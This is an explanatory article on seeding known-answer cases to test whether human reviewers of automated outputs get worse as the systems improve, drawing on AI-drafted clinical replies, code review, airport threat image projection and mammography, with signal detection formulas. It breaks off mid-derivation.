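# Using known-answer cases to test whether human reviewers get worse as the system they check improves

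## What the test measures, and why throughput figures cannot replace it

In human review of automated systems, a person checks what software produces before it takes effect. For example, a language model might draft an answer to a message that a patient sends through a hospital's website, and the doctor then sends the draft, corrects it, or writes a new one. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* includes a case in which a physician whose patient had a sore elbow received a 103-word draft and sent a 59-word reply instead. The draft raised the possibility of an x-ray or physical therapy and told the patient that no test results were available yet.

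If an abnormal result had come in that morning, the draft would read just as well, and only a doctor who opened the patient's record would notice that it was wrong. A hospital that relies on its doctors to catch such errors needs to know what share of the errors that would cause harm if sent they catch, and whether that share falls as the drafts get better.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of review capacity, cites Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems and be able to detect and deal with their failures. If reviewers' catch rate falls as the system improves, the fall can cancel out the improvement. Suppose doctors review 10,000 drafts a month and 2% contain a harmful error. If the doctors catch 80% of those 200 errors, they miss 40. If the software improves so that only 1% of drafts contain a harmful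 error, but the doctors catch only 60% of those 100 errors, they still miss 40.

There are four reasons to expect reviewers to get worse as the system improves. First, errors become rarer, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. Second, reviewers check less. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. Third, reviewers' skills fade once the system does the work that kept them fresh, which Lisanne Bainbridge described as an irony of automation in 1983. Fourth, the remaining errors are harder to see, because a better system no longer makes the crude ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

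Reviewers will not necessarily get worse, though. A reviewer with fewer errors to fix has more time for each doubtful case, and may learn where the system tends to go wrong. Naito replies that a more accurate system can also bring more output to check, which uses up the time saved. Such arguments are no substitute for measuring how reviewers perform.

### Cases with known answers

Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch requires knowing which cases contain errors. A known-answer case is one whose correct verdict somebody established independently before the reviewer saw it. In the hospital, that could be a draft reply that two senior doctors had already compared with the patient's record, line by line. If the hospital places the draft in a doctor's ordinary inbox without marking it as a test, the draft becomes a seeded case. The hospital could instead give its doctors the same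 drafts as an exam, which would be an announced test. However, doctors who know they are being scored may read more carefully than they do with sixty messages waiting.

If reviewers are getting worse, the decline should show first on hard cases. A hard case is one that competent reviewers often get wrong, or one on which the system makes an error that is easy to overlook, like the sentence about missing test results. Easy cases are less useful for detecting a decline. For example, nearly any doctor will catch a draft that opens with the wrong patient's name, both this year and next.

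Scoring the cases gives two rates. The catch rate is the share of erroneous cases that reviewers flag, and the miss rate is the share of those cases that they don't. The false alarm rate is the share of correct cases that they wrongly flag. Both rates are distinct from prevalence, the share of cases in the queue that contain an error. If 50 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, prevalence is 5%. If the doctors flag 40 of the 50 bad drafts and 95 of the 950 good ones, their catch rate is 80% and their false alarm rate is 10%.

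The false alarm rate matters because a high catch rate is easy to get. A doctor who rejected every draft would catch every error but make the software useless. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight by Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), therefore treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers evidence that something is wrong until there is enough to justify stepping in. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, separates people's ability to tell good cases from bad ones and their readiness to raise the alarm.

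In its simplest version, every case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it contains an error. Correct cases give little on average and erroneous cases give more, but both vary, and the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer flags a case whenever the evidence passes a certain line. The position of that line is the decision threshold: how much evidence the reviewer requires before flagging. The distance between the averages of the two curves, counted in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written d′. Its formula is

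d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

For a share p, z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For the doctors above, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 2.12. A reviewer who flags good and bad drafts at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is. The false alarm rate also determines the threshold, which is −z(false alarm rate) standard deviations above the average correct case, or 1.28 for the doctors.

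Now suppose that a year later the catch rate has dropped to 60%. Here are two ways in which that could have happened.

| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Second year, doctors more reluctant to flag | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Second year, doctors worse at telling errors apart | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The doctors who have become reluctant to flag drafts can still tell good drafts from bad ones, so changing their instructions might be enough to restore the old catch rate. If the doctors whose d′ has fallen were told to flag more, they would catch more bad drafts, but only by raising more false alarms as well. They need training, better tools, or perhaps just more time per draft.

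Reluctance to flag can be sensible. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models how people take advice from AI, including their response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. In that model, a neutral bias works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, but accepting more advice improves the result when the AI is more accurate. A doctor who defers more to a better system may therefore make more right decisions overall while catching a smaller share of the system's errors. To judge whether that is acceptable, the hospital needs to know the rate of right decisions, the share of errors caught, and how serious the remaining errors are.

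The formula assumes that both bell curves have the same width. This may not be true for real reviewers, so an organisation that reports d′ should report the two rates with it. Catching an error is also only part of effective oversight. Gaube and colleagues point out that the result also depends on what the reviewer can do about the error. A seeded case gives little evidence of whether a manager would let the correction stand.

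### Overrides, minutes and finished reviews

Few organisations have these rates. Most have throughput metrics instead, which measure review activity, such as cases per hour, review time, backlog size and the override rate (how often reviewers change or reject the system's output). The software logs them at no extra cost. They are useful for planning staff, but they don't show whether the checking works.

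The override count cannot show what share of errors reviewers catch, though it looks the most promising of the throughput figures because each override records a person disagreeing with the machine. Say that reviewers make 40 justified overrides a month. The system could equally have made 50 errors, of which they caught 80% and missed 10, or 100 errors, of which they caught 40% and missed 60. The count is the number of errors multiplied by the catch rate, so it cannot determine either one alone. Naito puts this in general terms. If V is the number of outputs, p the chance that an output contains an error and d the chance that a reviewer detects it, then the institution observes Vpd errors and does not see the other Vp(1 − d).

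Tracking the number of overrides over time does not show whether reviewers are getting worse. If overrides fall from 40 to 20, the system may have halved its errors while reviewers kept catching the same share of them. Or the system may be no better, and reviewers now catch 40% of its errors where they used to catch 80%. A manager cannot tell from the log which of these happened. Some overrides also replace a correct output with a wrong one, which makes the count even harder to interpret. An expert could review the overrides to identify those mistakes, but would not find the errors that reviewers missed, because those are in the approved cases.

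*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises doubts about whether the officers were exercising their own judgment. The agreement rate cannot resolve those doubts because it doesn't show how many of the system's errors the officers caught. In 1,000 assessments, 95% agreement means the officers departed from the recommendation 50 times. If the system was wrong 50 times and the officers departed from it on exactly those occasions, they caught every error. If it was wrong 200 times, they caught at most a quarter.

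The override rate fails for another reason in the doctor's inbox, where a doctor can edit a draft heavily without correcting its errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, and reports that in real-world pilots clinicians nearly always needed to edit a draft before sending it. Researchers commonly measured this editing by message length and by edit distance, a count of how much the text changed. A doctor who adds a friendly sentence and trims a long paragraph increases the edit distance, but may leave in the false statement about test results.

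Counts of finished reviews are even weaker evidence. In *meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a case from recruitment. A tool scores job candidates as red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review every score. Instead, the manager concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. A count of completed reviews could include all those glances. Timing the reviews would expose this manager, but a long review is little proof of careful checking, because the reviewer may have been confused or away from the open file.

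Throughput figures can also do harm when they become targets. Between 2016 and 2019 the Australian government ran Robodebt, an automated scheme that matched tax records against the incomes welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, in part because performance targets favoured the number of notices over their accuracy. A weekly count of notices would have made the office look productive despite the poor review.

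In *Human review*, a page of regulatory guidance, the ICO expects organisations that use AI to log overrides with the reasons for each. As an optional measure, it suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. These exercises are close to seeded cases and, unlike the log, could produce a catch rate.

### Accuracy in the queue

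An organisation might have experts re-check a random sample of finished cases, then report the share that the reviewers decided correctly. This measures accuracy and is much better than counting overrides, but it can still mislead when the system changes.

When errors are rare, accuracy depends mostly on how reviewers handle correct cases. If 1% of drafts contain an error, a doctor who approves everything without reading it is right 99% of the time. Reviewers with the same accuracy can also make quite different mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each check 100 erroneous and 100 correct cases. The first catches 80 errors and raises 20 false alarms, while the second catches 65 errors and raises 5 false alarms. Both are right in 160 of the 200 cases, but the second misses 35 errors and the first only 20. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) examines this problem by applying signal detection theory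 to decisions made with AI.

Changes in the mix of cases cause the most trouble for comparisons over time. Suppose reviewers decide 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard cases correctly, and the queue holds equal numbers of each. Their accuracy is 82.5%. Then the organisation starts approving the simplest cases automatically, and easy cases shrink to a fifth of the queue. Accuracy falls to 75% (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70%). Somebody will probably take this as a sign of declining standards, although the reviewers are as accurate as before on each kind of case.

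Overall accuracy can also rise while reviewers get worse, which is more worrying. If the system improves until 90% of the queue is easy, and reviewers' accuracy falls to 93% on easy cases and 60% on hard ones, their overall accuracy still rises from 82.5% to 89.7%.

Testers can avoid this problem by scoring hard cases separately and giving reviewers an anchor set of known-answer cases that stays the same from one period to the next. Since last year's errors may not resemble the ones the current system makes, testers also need a refreshed set, newly drawn from the current version's errors.

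### A company that doubled its output

The best recent record of throughput figures during a surge in AI output is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within twelve months. Output was measured as merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check, and merging it adds the changes to the shared code.

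The data covered 196,212 pull requests. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Because output was rising across the company for other reasons too, He and colleagues estimated the effect of AI by measuring how much each developer's monthly count changed after they started using AI tools, then subtracting the change over the same months among developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate of the increase associated with AI use is a factor of 1.46.

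Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of human reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an automated reviewer checked rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviewers left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from about 39%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at around half.

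If checking had collapsed, one might expect problems to appear later in the process. He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", which is a little generous, since a footnote reports a drift from 91% to 85%. They concede that the merge rate reveals little about quality once review has become lenient or automatic, because pull requests no longer face the same check. They put more weight on reverts, the pull requests that undo an earlier change, and the share of these fell slightly. Developers opened more bug fixes in the week after merging AI-labelled code, but they also opened more new features, by about the same margin, so they seem simply to have been busier.

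He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems fair, but it is a much weaker claim than that reviewers were still catching errors. A revert happens only when somebody notices a defect and decides to undo the change, so every one of these series counts an unnoticed defect as a success. Even if developers reverted every defect that slipped through, a flat revert rate could have two explanations. Perhaps 10 in 100 pull requests were defective and reviewers caught 80% of them, both before and after the surge. Or perhaps AI tools cut the defects to 4 in 100 while the catch rate fell to 50%. In both cases, two defects per hundred pull requests get through. He and colleagues warn that growing volume dilutes the revert share, that their proxies miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and that they cannot rule out harm to quality.

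The time data are no easier to interpret. After the target came in, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer than others from the first human review to the merge, and drew about 9% more human comments. He and colleagues lean towards the view that reviewers were more engaged. But the time to merge includes waiting for a busy colleague as well as studying the pull request, and neither figure measures how many defects the extra time and comments uncovered.

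These figures don't include the number of defective pull requests that reached a human reviewer, so nobody can say what share the reviewers caught in 2024 or in 2026. The company could have compared the reviewers' catch rates if it had slipped pull requests with known defects into the same reviewers' queues before the surge and again in April 2026.

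## Airport baggage screening: fake threats projected into live X-ray images

For more than twenty years, airports have seeded known-answer cases among the real bags that screeners check. Their X-ray machines can add a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, a technique known as threat image projection (TIP). The system records whether the screener, the security officer who reads the images, notices the fake threat.

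In most research on TIP, the X-ray machine provides only an image, so screeners are not checking an automated system's verdict. Their work still resembles reviewing a very good system in that the threats they look for almost never appear.

### From image library to score

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how the technique works for cabin baggage at a European airport. The airport used two types of X-ray machine, each with a library of about 1,000 prerecorded threat images. Most showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. Each item appeared in four images, taken from different angles. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

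For about 3 bags in 100, the software draws a threat from the library at random and merges it into the X-ray of the real bag at a random position. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without it, since nobody has yet cleared the real contents. If it wasn't, colleagues search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A screener who doesn't respond to a projection in time gets a message about the miss. The system records every projection as a hit or a miss, and the share of hits is the screener's catch rate.

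In hold baggage screening, the software can show an X-ray of an entire bag that doesn't exist, with or without a bomb in it, because many hold screeners sit away from the passengers and never see the luggage. Cabin screeners would notice that the bag on the screen had not arrived on the belt.

European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose catch rate for projected threats is below a set minimum, and some airports reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

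### How many projections it takes to score one person

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, examined whether screeners' scores on the fake threats are consistent enough to judge individuals. The software picks threats at random, so no two screeners take the same test. Hofer and Schwaninger therefore compared each screener's catch rate on even days with their catch rate on odd days. If the scores reflect a lasting skill, screeners who do well on even days should also do well on odd days.

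Scores were mostly not consistent for 333 cabin screeners, who saw one projected threat per 50 bags. The correlation was 0.19 with one month of data and only 0.33 with seven. For 74 hold screeners, who saw one projected threat per 30 bags, it was 0.70 with one month of data, above 0.9 with six months and 0.94 with sixteen. Pooling several months of data helps because a short period contains few projected threats, so a screener's score depends heavily on which ones happened to appear. Even so, the cabin scores were less consistent with seven months of data than the hold scores were with one.

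Hofer and Schwaninger offer two explanations. First, the cabin library was too easy, so nearly all screeners caught nearly all the threats, and the small differences between screeners were largely luck. Second, the difficulty of the cabin images varied at random. Earlier experiments had shown that a threat is harder to recognise from an unusual viewpoint, when other objects overlap it, or when the bag is cluttered. A cabin threat could appear in an empty corner of a bag for one screener and behind a laptop for another. In the hold images, each bomb always appeared in the same place in the same bag.

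They recommend a large image library that represents the range of prohibited items and varies in difficulty, possibly without the easiest and hardest images. They don't give a minimum size, but their library for hold baggage is an example of how to build one. Police experts chose 64 bombs of different types and combined each with eight bags of graded difficulty. Adding a harmless version of every bag brought the total to about a thousand images.

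Buser and colleagues later analysed a much larger record of 1,199,838 projections shown to 728 cabin baggage screeners between July 2015 and June 2019. They calculated reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication of a screener's performance. Decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, need at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9.

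Reliability grows with the number of projections according to a standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the first half-year, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Raising it to 0.9 takes about 3.9 times as many, or roughly 360. The formula behind this estimate matched the airport's data well, but the number of projections needed doubled over the four years.

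| Reliability | Projections needed, first half-year | Projections needed, eighth half-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

The average screener saw 345 projections in half a year. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners saw too few to reach a reliability of 0.8, and none saw enough to reach 0.9.

This was because scores had improved. The average catch rate was below 90% for the first two and a half years and then kept climbing, which left less room for screeners to differ. Screeners may have become better at finding threats or come to recognise the pictures, and Buser and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Growing familiarity with test images could hide a real decline in reviewers' performance.

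Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average approaches 90%. This would help distinguish between screeners, but it would also make the test harder, so a later drop in the average might be due only to the new images. To track performance over time, an airport would have to separately score the images it kept (its anchor set).

Low reliability matters less for measuring a whole workforce's average than for ranking individual screeners. The airport collected about 150,000 projections in a typical half-year, enough to measure the average catch rate very precisely. A fall from 92% to 88% would be obvious even if nobody could tell which screeners were responsible.

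### Whether the scores predict real detection

A score on fake threats is useful only if screeners who catch the fakes also catch real threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projected images from an airport and judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. A screener could catch such a threat by noticing that the image was faked.

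To find out how much this inflates the scores, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 other screeners search the same 600 images, with and without the threats. Threats at an odd angle to their surroundings were easier to find, but threats that seemed to pass through other objects were not. Clutter made threats harder to find largely because more objects lay on top of them. Without the badly aligned threats, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Flaws appeared in about 7% of images of bags and about 45% of images of loose items in a tray, so an airport could avoid many of them by projecting threats mainly into bags.

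The better check is a covert test, in which an auditor tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues matched 1,184 covert tests with the projection scores of the screeners involved. For each standard deviation increase in projection score, the odds of finding the real item were nearly 50% higher. For a screener at the airport's average pass rate of 79%, that increase corresponds to a pass rate of about 85%. An earlier comparison by Mitroff and colleagues, which they cite, found a moderate correlation in one data set and none in another.

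Screeners caught a smaller share of the real items than of the projected ones. A 90% catch rate on projections therefore doesn't mean that screeners find 90% of real weapons, though the scores can still help compare groups of screeners or time periods. Covert tests are also an imperfect measure, because the airport's own quality team decides what the auditors carry and how they hide it.

### Why the catch rate needs a second number

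Hofer and Schwaninger, in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, give the example of the day after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when many screeners rejected bags at the slightest doubt. Their catch rate and false alarm rate both rose, while their sensitivity stayed about the same. Screeners also differ in how readily they raise the alarm. In the 2005 cabin study, individual screeners raised it on between 0% and 19% of bags without a projection.

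Hofer and Schwaninger therefore recommend reporting sensitivity rather than the catch rate alone, and using more than one measure of it. When 62 trainees rated their confidence in each decision, the pattern of their answers did not fit the bell curves behind d′. An alternative, A′, makes no explicit assumption about the curves. With H for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate, and H at least as large as F, it is

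A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

It equals 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance, although it isn't fully independent of a person's readiness to flag.

Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, prefers a third measure, dₐ, which allows the curves to have different widths. Several studies of X-ray search suggest that the curve for harmless bags is only about 0.6 times as wide as the curve for bags with a threat. If s is that ratio, then

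dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

The three measures can lead to different conclusions. The table applies each one to the invented figures for doctors who check drafts, with s set to 0.6.

| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | dₐ | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.91 |
| Second year, fewer flags of both kinds | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.88 |
| Second year, same false alarm rate | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.85 |

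The doctors in the middle row have only become reluctant to flag if judged by d′, but have also lost some of their ability if judged by the other two measures. To find out why its catch rate fell, an organisation would have to check which assumption suits its cases, for instance by asking reviewers how confident they are in each decision.

Cabin projections can't settle this, because they don't provide a reliable false alarm rate. An alarm on a bag without a projection isn't necessarily false, since the bag may contain a real knife or, far more often, an oversized bottle of shampoo. Buser and colleagues had only total counts of such alarms, so their four-year record contains catch rates but no false alarm rates. In hold screening, the harmless images provide the false alarm rate.

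### Rare threats and long shifts

Searchers can miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate quadrupled when targets appeared in 1% of bags instead of 50%. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of such experiments, searchers become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, so their catch rate and false alarm rate both fall. They also decide sooner that an image has no target, and look directly at fewer objects in each image.

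Many of those experiments used untrained volunteers. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found the same effect in newly trained US screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners searched X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Threats were scarce in the first three sets, plentiful in the fourth and scarce again in the fifth. The screeners detected threats better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. Practice may explain part of that lasting improvement, since the fifth set came last.

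*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews seven earlier laboratory attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, but this also produced more false alarms. Mixing common targets in with the rare ones did not help people find the rare ones. Airports project fake threats at a low, steady rate rather than in bursts, so these experiments only indirectly support the idea that projections keep screeners alert.

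Long shifts are another suspected cause of missed threats. European rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes. Buser tested this limit in a one-hour laboratory task and found that screeners maintained their performance for the full hour, with or without breaks. In a four-month field study at a European airport, screeners worked from a separate room for up to 60 minutes at a time. The longer they worked, the faster they processed images and the fewer bags they rejected. Their catch rate fell over time only when they had to screen many images per minute.

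Buser attributes the changes mainly to greater reluctance to reject bags, rather than a loss of ability, and suggests airports could consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. In the field study, a manager who saw only processing times and rejections on busy shifts would have thought screeners were becoming more efficient while they were missing more threats.

### When a machine marks the bomb

Some X-ray machines for cabin baggage now search for explosives automatically and draw a frame around anything suspicious. The screener then has to check the machine's output, which is sometimes wrong.

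Screeners respond to how often an automated explosives detector is right. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 screeners with simulated detectors of varying quality. The detectors helped little when screeners already did well without them, but a good detector helped a lot with harder threats. When only 30% of a detector's alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on difficult targets. A more accurate detector may therefore make reviewers better at acting on the threats it finds, but the concern is how they handle the threats it misses.

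*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. In the simulation, 99 airport screeners searched 534 images that contained 64 bombs, 32 guns and 32 knives. The machine drew frames around 48 of the bombs and missed 16. It also drew 32 frames where there was no bomb. One group of screeners saw these false frames on harmless bags, another saw them on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and a third saw half of them on each kind of bag.

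The three groups caught between 90% and 93% of all the bombs. Even if they caught every bomb the machine marked, they must have found at least 60% to 72% of the 16 it missed. That is reassuring, but no group worked without the machine, so the experiment can't show whether screeners would have caught more of those 16 unaided.

Screeners missed more knives when the machine, which was built to find explosives, sometimes framed the wrong part of a bag that contained a weapon. Miss rates differed by about eight percentage points between groups. A test that included only bombs would not have detected this problem.

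Several features of the experiment probably made the screeners more careful than they would be at work. Nearly a quarter of the images contained a threat, and the screeners knew the machine's error rates. Only 48 of the machine's 80 alarms were correct, which Huegli and colleagues consider too few for anyone to become complacent. The results are therefore weak evidence of how screeners would perform with a machine that is nearly always right, which is the case that matters most when an automated system improves.

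Airports could also stop asking screeners to decide about marked bags. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, conclude that explosives detectors would increase the number of bombs found, and that airports should consider sending every marked bag straight to a further search. Screeners would then look for the bombs that the machine had missed, along with guns and knives. The checkpoint could find more bombs overall while its screeners became worse at that job. To detect such a decline, an airport would have to score projected bombs without a frame separately from those with one.

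### A test that also keeps people alert

Airports use projections both to measure and to raise screeners' vigilance. The projections make threats appear more often, and the messages give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get. Both may improve the catch rate, so the scores describe how screeners perform with projections on. This is not a problem at an airport that projects threats all year, because its screeners always work under those conditions. But an organisation that seeded cases for a month and then stopped might measure a higher catch rate than its reviewers maintained afterwards.

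Seeding can also reduce the decline in vigilance that it is meant to detect. Suppose a hospital's software improves until errors fall from 5% of drafts to 1%. If the hospital replaces 3% of the queue with seeded errors throughout, the share of bad drafts that doctors see falls from about 8% to about 4%, a drop of half instead of four-fifths. Their vigilance may hold up better than it would have without seeding. The hospital may welcome that, but it can't use the result to predict what would happen in a department that doesn't seed.

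Buser and colleagues warn that feedback can also mislead screeners, because those who see threats only as projections may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that no projection is present. They recommend frequent covert tests so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

None of these studies compares screeners' catch rates before and after an airport installed better detection machines. The four-year record came close, because the airport tried out several new screening systems during that time. But Buser and colleagues excluded the data from those systems, and the machines they included had no automatic explosives detection. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025), from a Swiss security research centre, describes newer systems that also highlight guns and knives, and raises the question of whether screeners concentrate less when they use one. An airport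 about to install such a system could still make this comparison by scoring its screeners on the same set of projections before and after the change.

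## Breast screening: known cancers slipped into a hospital's reading queue

Hospitals can also seed known-answer cases, but it is harder than at airports because every case needs a patient. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) did this with mammograms (breast X-rays) in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. About 3 in 1,000 screening mammograms show a cancer. The team slipped 50 known cancers into a hospital's reading queue, then gave the same cases to some of the same radiologists in a laboratory, where half of the cases were cancers. The radiologists missed 30% of those cancers in the queue and 12% in the laboratory.

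The experiment is useful here because it tests whether experts at work catch a smaller share of what they are looking for when it is rare. The readers saw images that detection software had marked, but they were not judging an automated system's verdicts.

### An invented patient for every case

Robyn Birdwell, the radiologist on the team, chose 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without. Screening had found some of the cancers, and biopsies had confirmed them. Others were on mammograms taken one or two years before the diagnosis. The original readers had called these mammograms normal, but Birdwell could see the cancer in retrospect. These missed cancers are hard cases almost by definition. The women with normal mammograms had shown no sign of cancer for at least two more years.

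The team gave each case a suitable medical history and a fictitious name, requisition number, patient number and date of birth, keeping the true birth year. They blocked the cases from official reporting. Radiologists who tried to file a final abnormal report on a seeded case learned then that it was a test, but those who passed a seeded cancer as normal were not told.

Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience had agreed to take part. Over nine months, the team added the 100 cases to the batches these radiologists read a few hours or days after the images were taken. Each case went through the queue once, so only one radiologist read it. Nobody reported recognising a seeded case.

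Seeding the known cancers slowly kept cancers rare in the queue. Prevalence rose from about 0.3% to about 1%, which Evans and colleagues considered too small a change to affect the results. That increase still means that roughly seven in ten of the cancers in the queue during those months were seeded.

Nine months after the seeding ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. The team chose the six by availability, without looking at their results in the queue. They knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers.

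### More misses in the queue

The table adds d′ and the decision threshold, calculated with the formulas for overlapping bell curves.

| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue, about 1% cancers | 70% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Laboratory, 50% cancers | 88% | 27% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Most of the cancers missed in the queue were visible to these radiologists. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15, and at least one of the six found each of the other eight. The six had also read 41% of the seeded cases, and the pattern was the same when Evans and colleagues looked only at those. So the gap doesn't seem to come from the eight radiologists who didn't take part in the laboratory reading being worse.

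Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses to the rarity of cancer, which they expect mainly to make people more reluctant to report it. In the table, however, the threshold rises only slightly, while d′ falls a lot. If d′ had stayed at 1.8 and only the threshold had changed, the catch rate would have dropped from 88% to about 83%. Taken at face value, the rest of the drop, to 70%, means that the radiologists were worse at telling cancers from normal tissue.

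There is too little data to rely on that split. The false alarm rate in the queue is based on 10 alarms among 50 normal cases. If there had been 5 alarms instead, d′ in the queue would also have been 1.8, and a higher threshold would explain the whole drop. Chance could explain the difference in false alarms, but not the difference in misses.

Pooling the readers adds to the problem because it can make d′ look too low. Each radiologist read only seven or eight seeded cases, so Evans and colleagues had to treat the whole practice as one reader. Suppose two readers both have a d′ of 1.8, but one flags 42% of normal cases and catches 95% of cancers, while the other flags 5% and catches 58%. On average, they catch 76% of cancers and flag 24% of normal cases, which gives a d′ of only 1.4. The laboratory rates are averages too, but over fewer people, who all read the same cases.

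A laboratory study that Evans and colleagues cite suggests that the threshold matters more. In that study, prevalence did not change the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a reader finds a random abnormal image more suspicious than a random normal one. A reanalysis found that it did change how confident the readers were.

### Rarity and setting changed together

The experiment's main weakness, as stated in the paper, is that the radiologists worked in a clinic when cancers were rare and in a laboratory when they were common, so some other difference between the two settings could have caused the extra misses.

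Evans and colleagues argue that nobody could run the ideal version of the experiment. If they had raised prevalence in the queue to even 10%, the radiologists would have known at once that something was odd. Keeping prevalence at 1% in the laboratory would have meant reading about 5,000 cases to include 50 cancers. They also doubt that motivation explains the result, since radiologists should try harder for patients they believe to be real.

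That deals with only one of the alternatives. In the clinic, an unnecessary recall brings a healthy woman back for more tests, while in the laboratory it affects no patient. Radiologists might therefore flag more freely in a laboratory even if cancers were just as rare there. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, mention a related pressure in Australia, where national standards suggest recalling no more than 10% of women at a first screening and 5% at later ones. Evans and colleagues suggest separating the effect of rarity from that of setting by also seeding cases among women called back for a second examination, where cancers are much more common.

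### Why a careful reviewer catches fewer rare errors

Even a reviewer whose ability never changes should flag fewer cases as errors become rarer, because the same suspicious sign is more likely to be a false alarm when nearly every case is correct.

In the bell-curve model, the evidence from correct cases is centred on 0 and the evidence from erroneous cases on d′. Say that a case gives evidence x. Dividing the height of the second curve at x by the height of the first gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that evidence is if the case contains an error:

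exp(d′x − d′²/2)

Let p be the prevalence, m the cost of a miss and a the cost of a false alarm. Before looking at the case, the odds that it contains an error are p / (1 − p). Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after looking. Flagging is the better choice when those odds are greater than a / m. Solving for x gives the best threshold:

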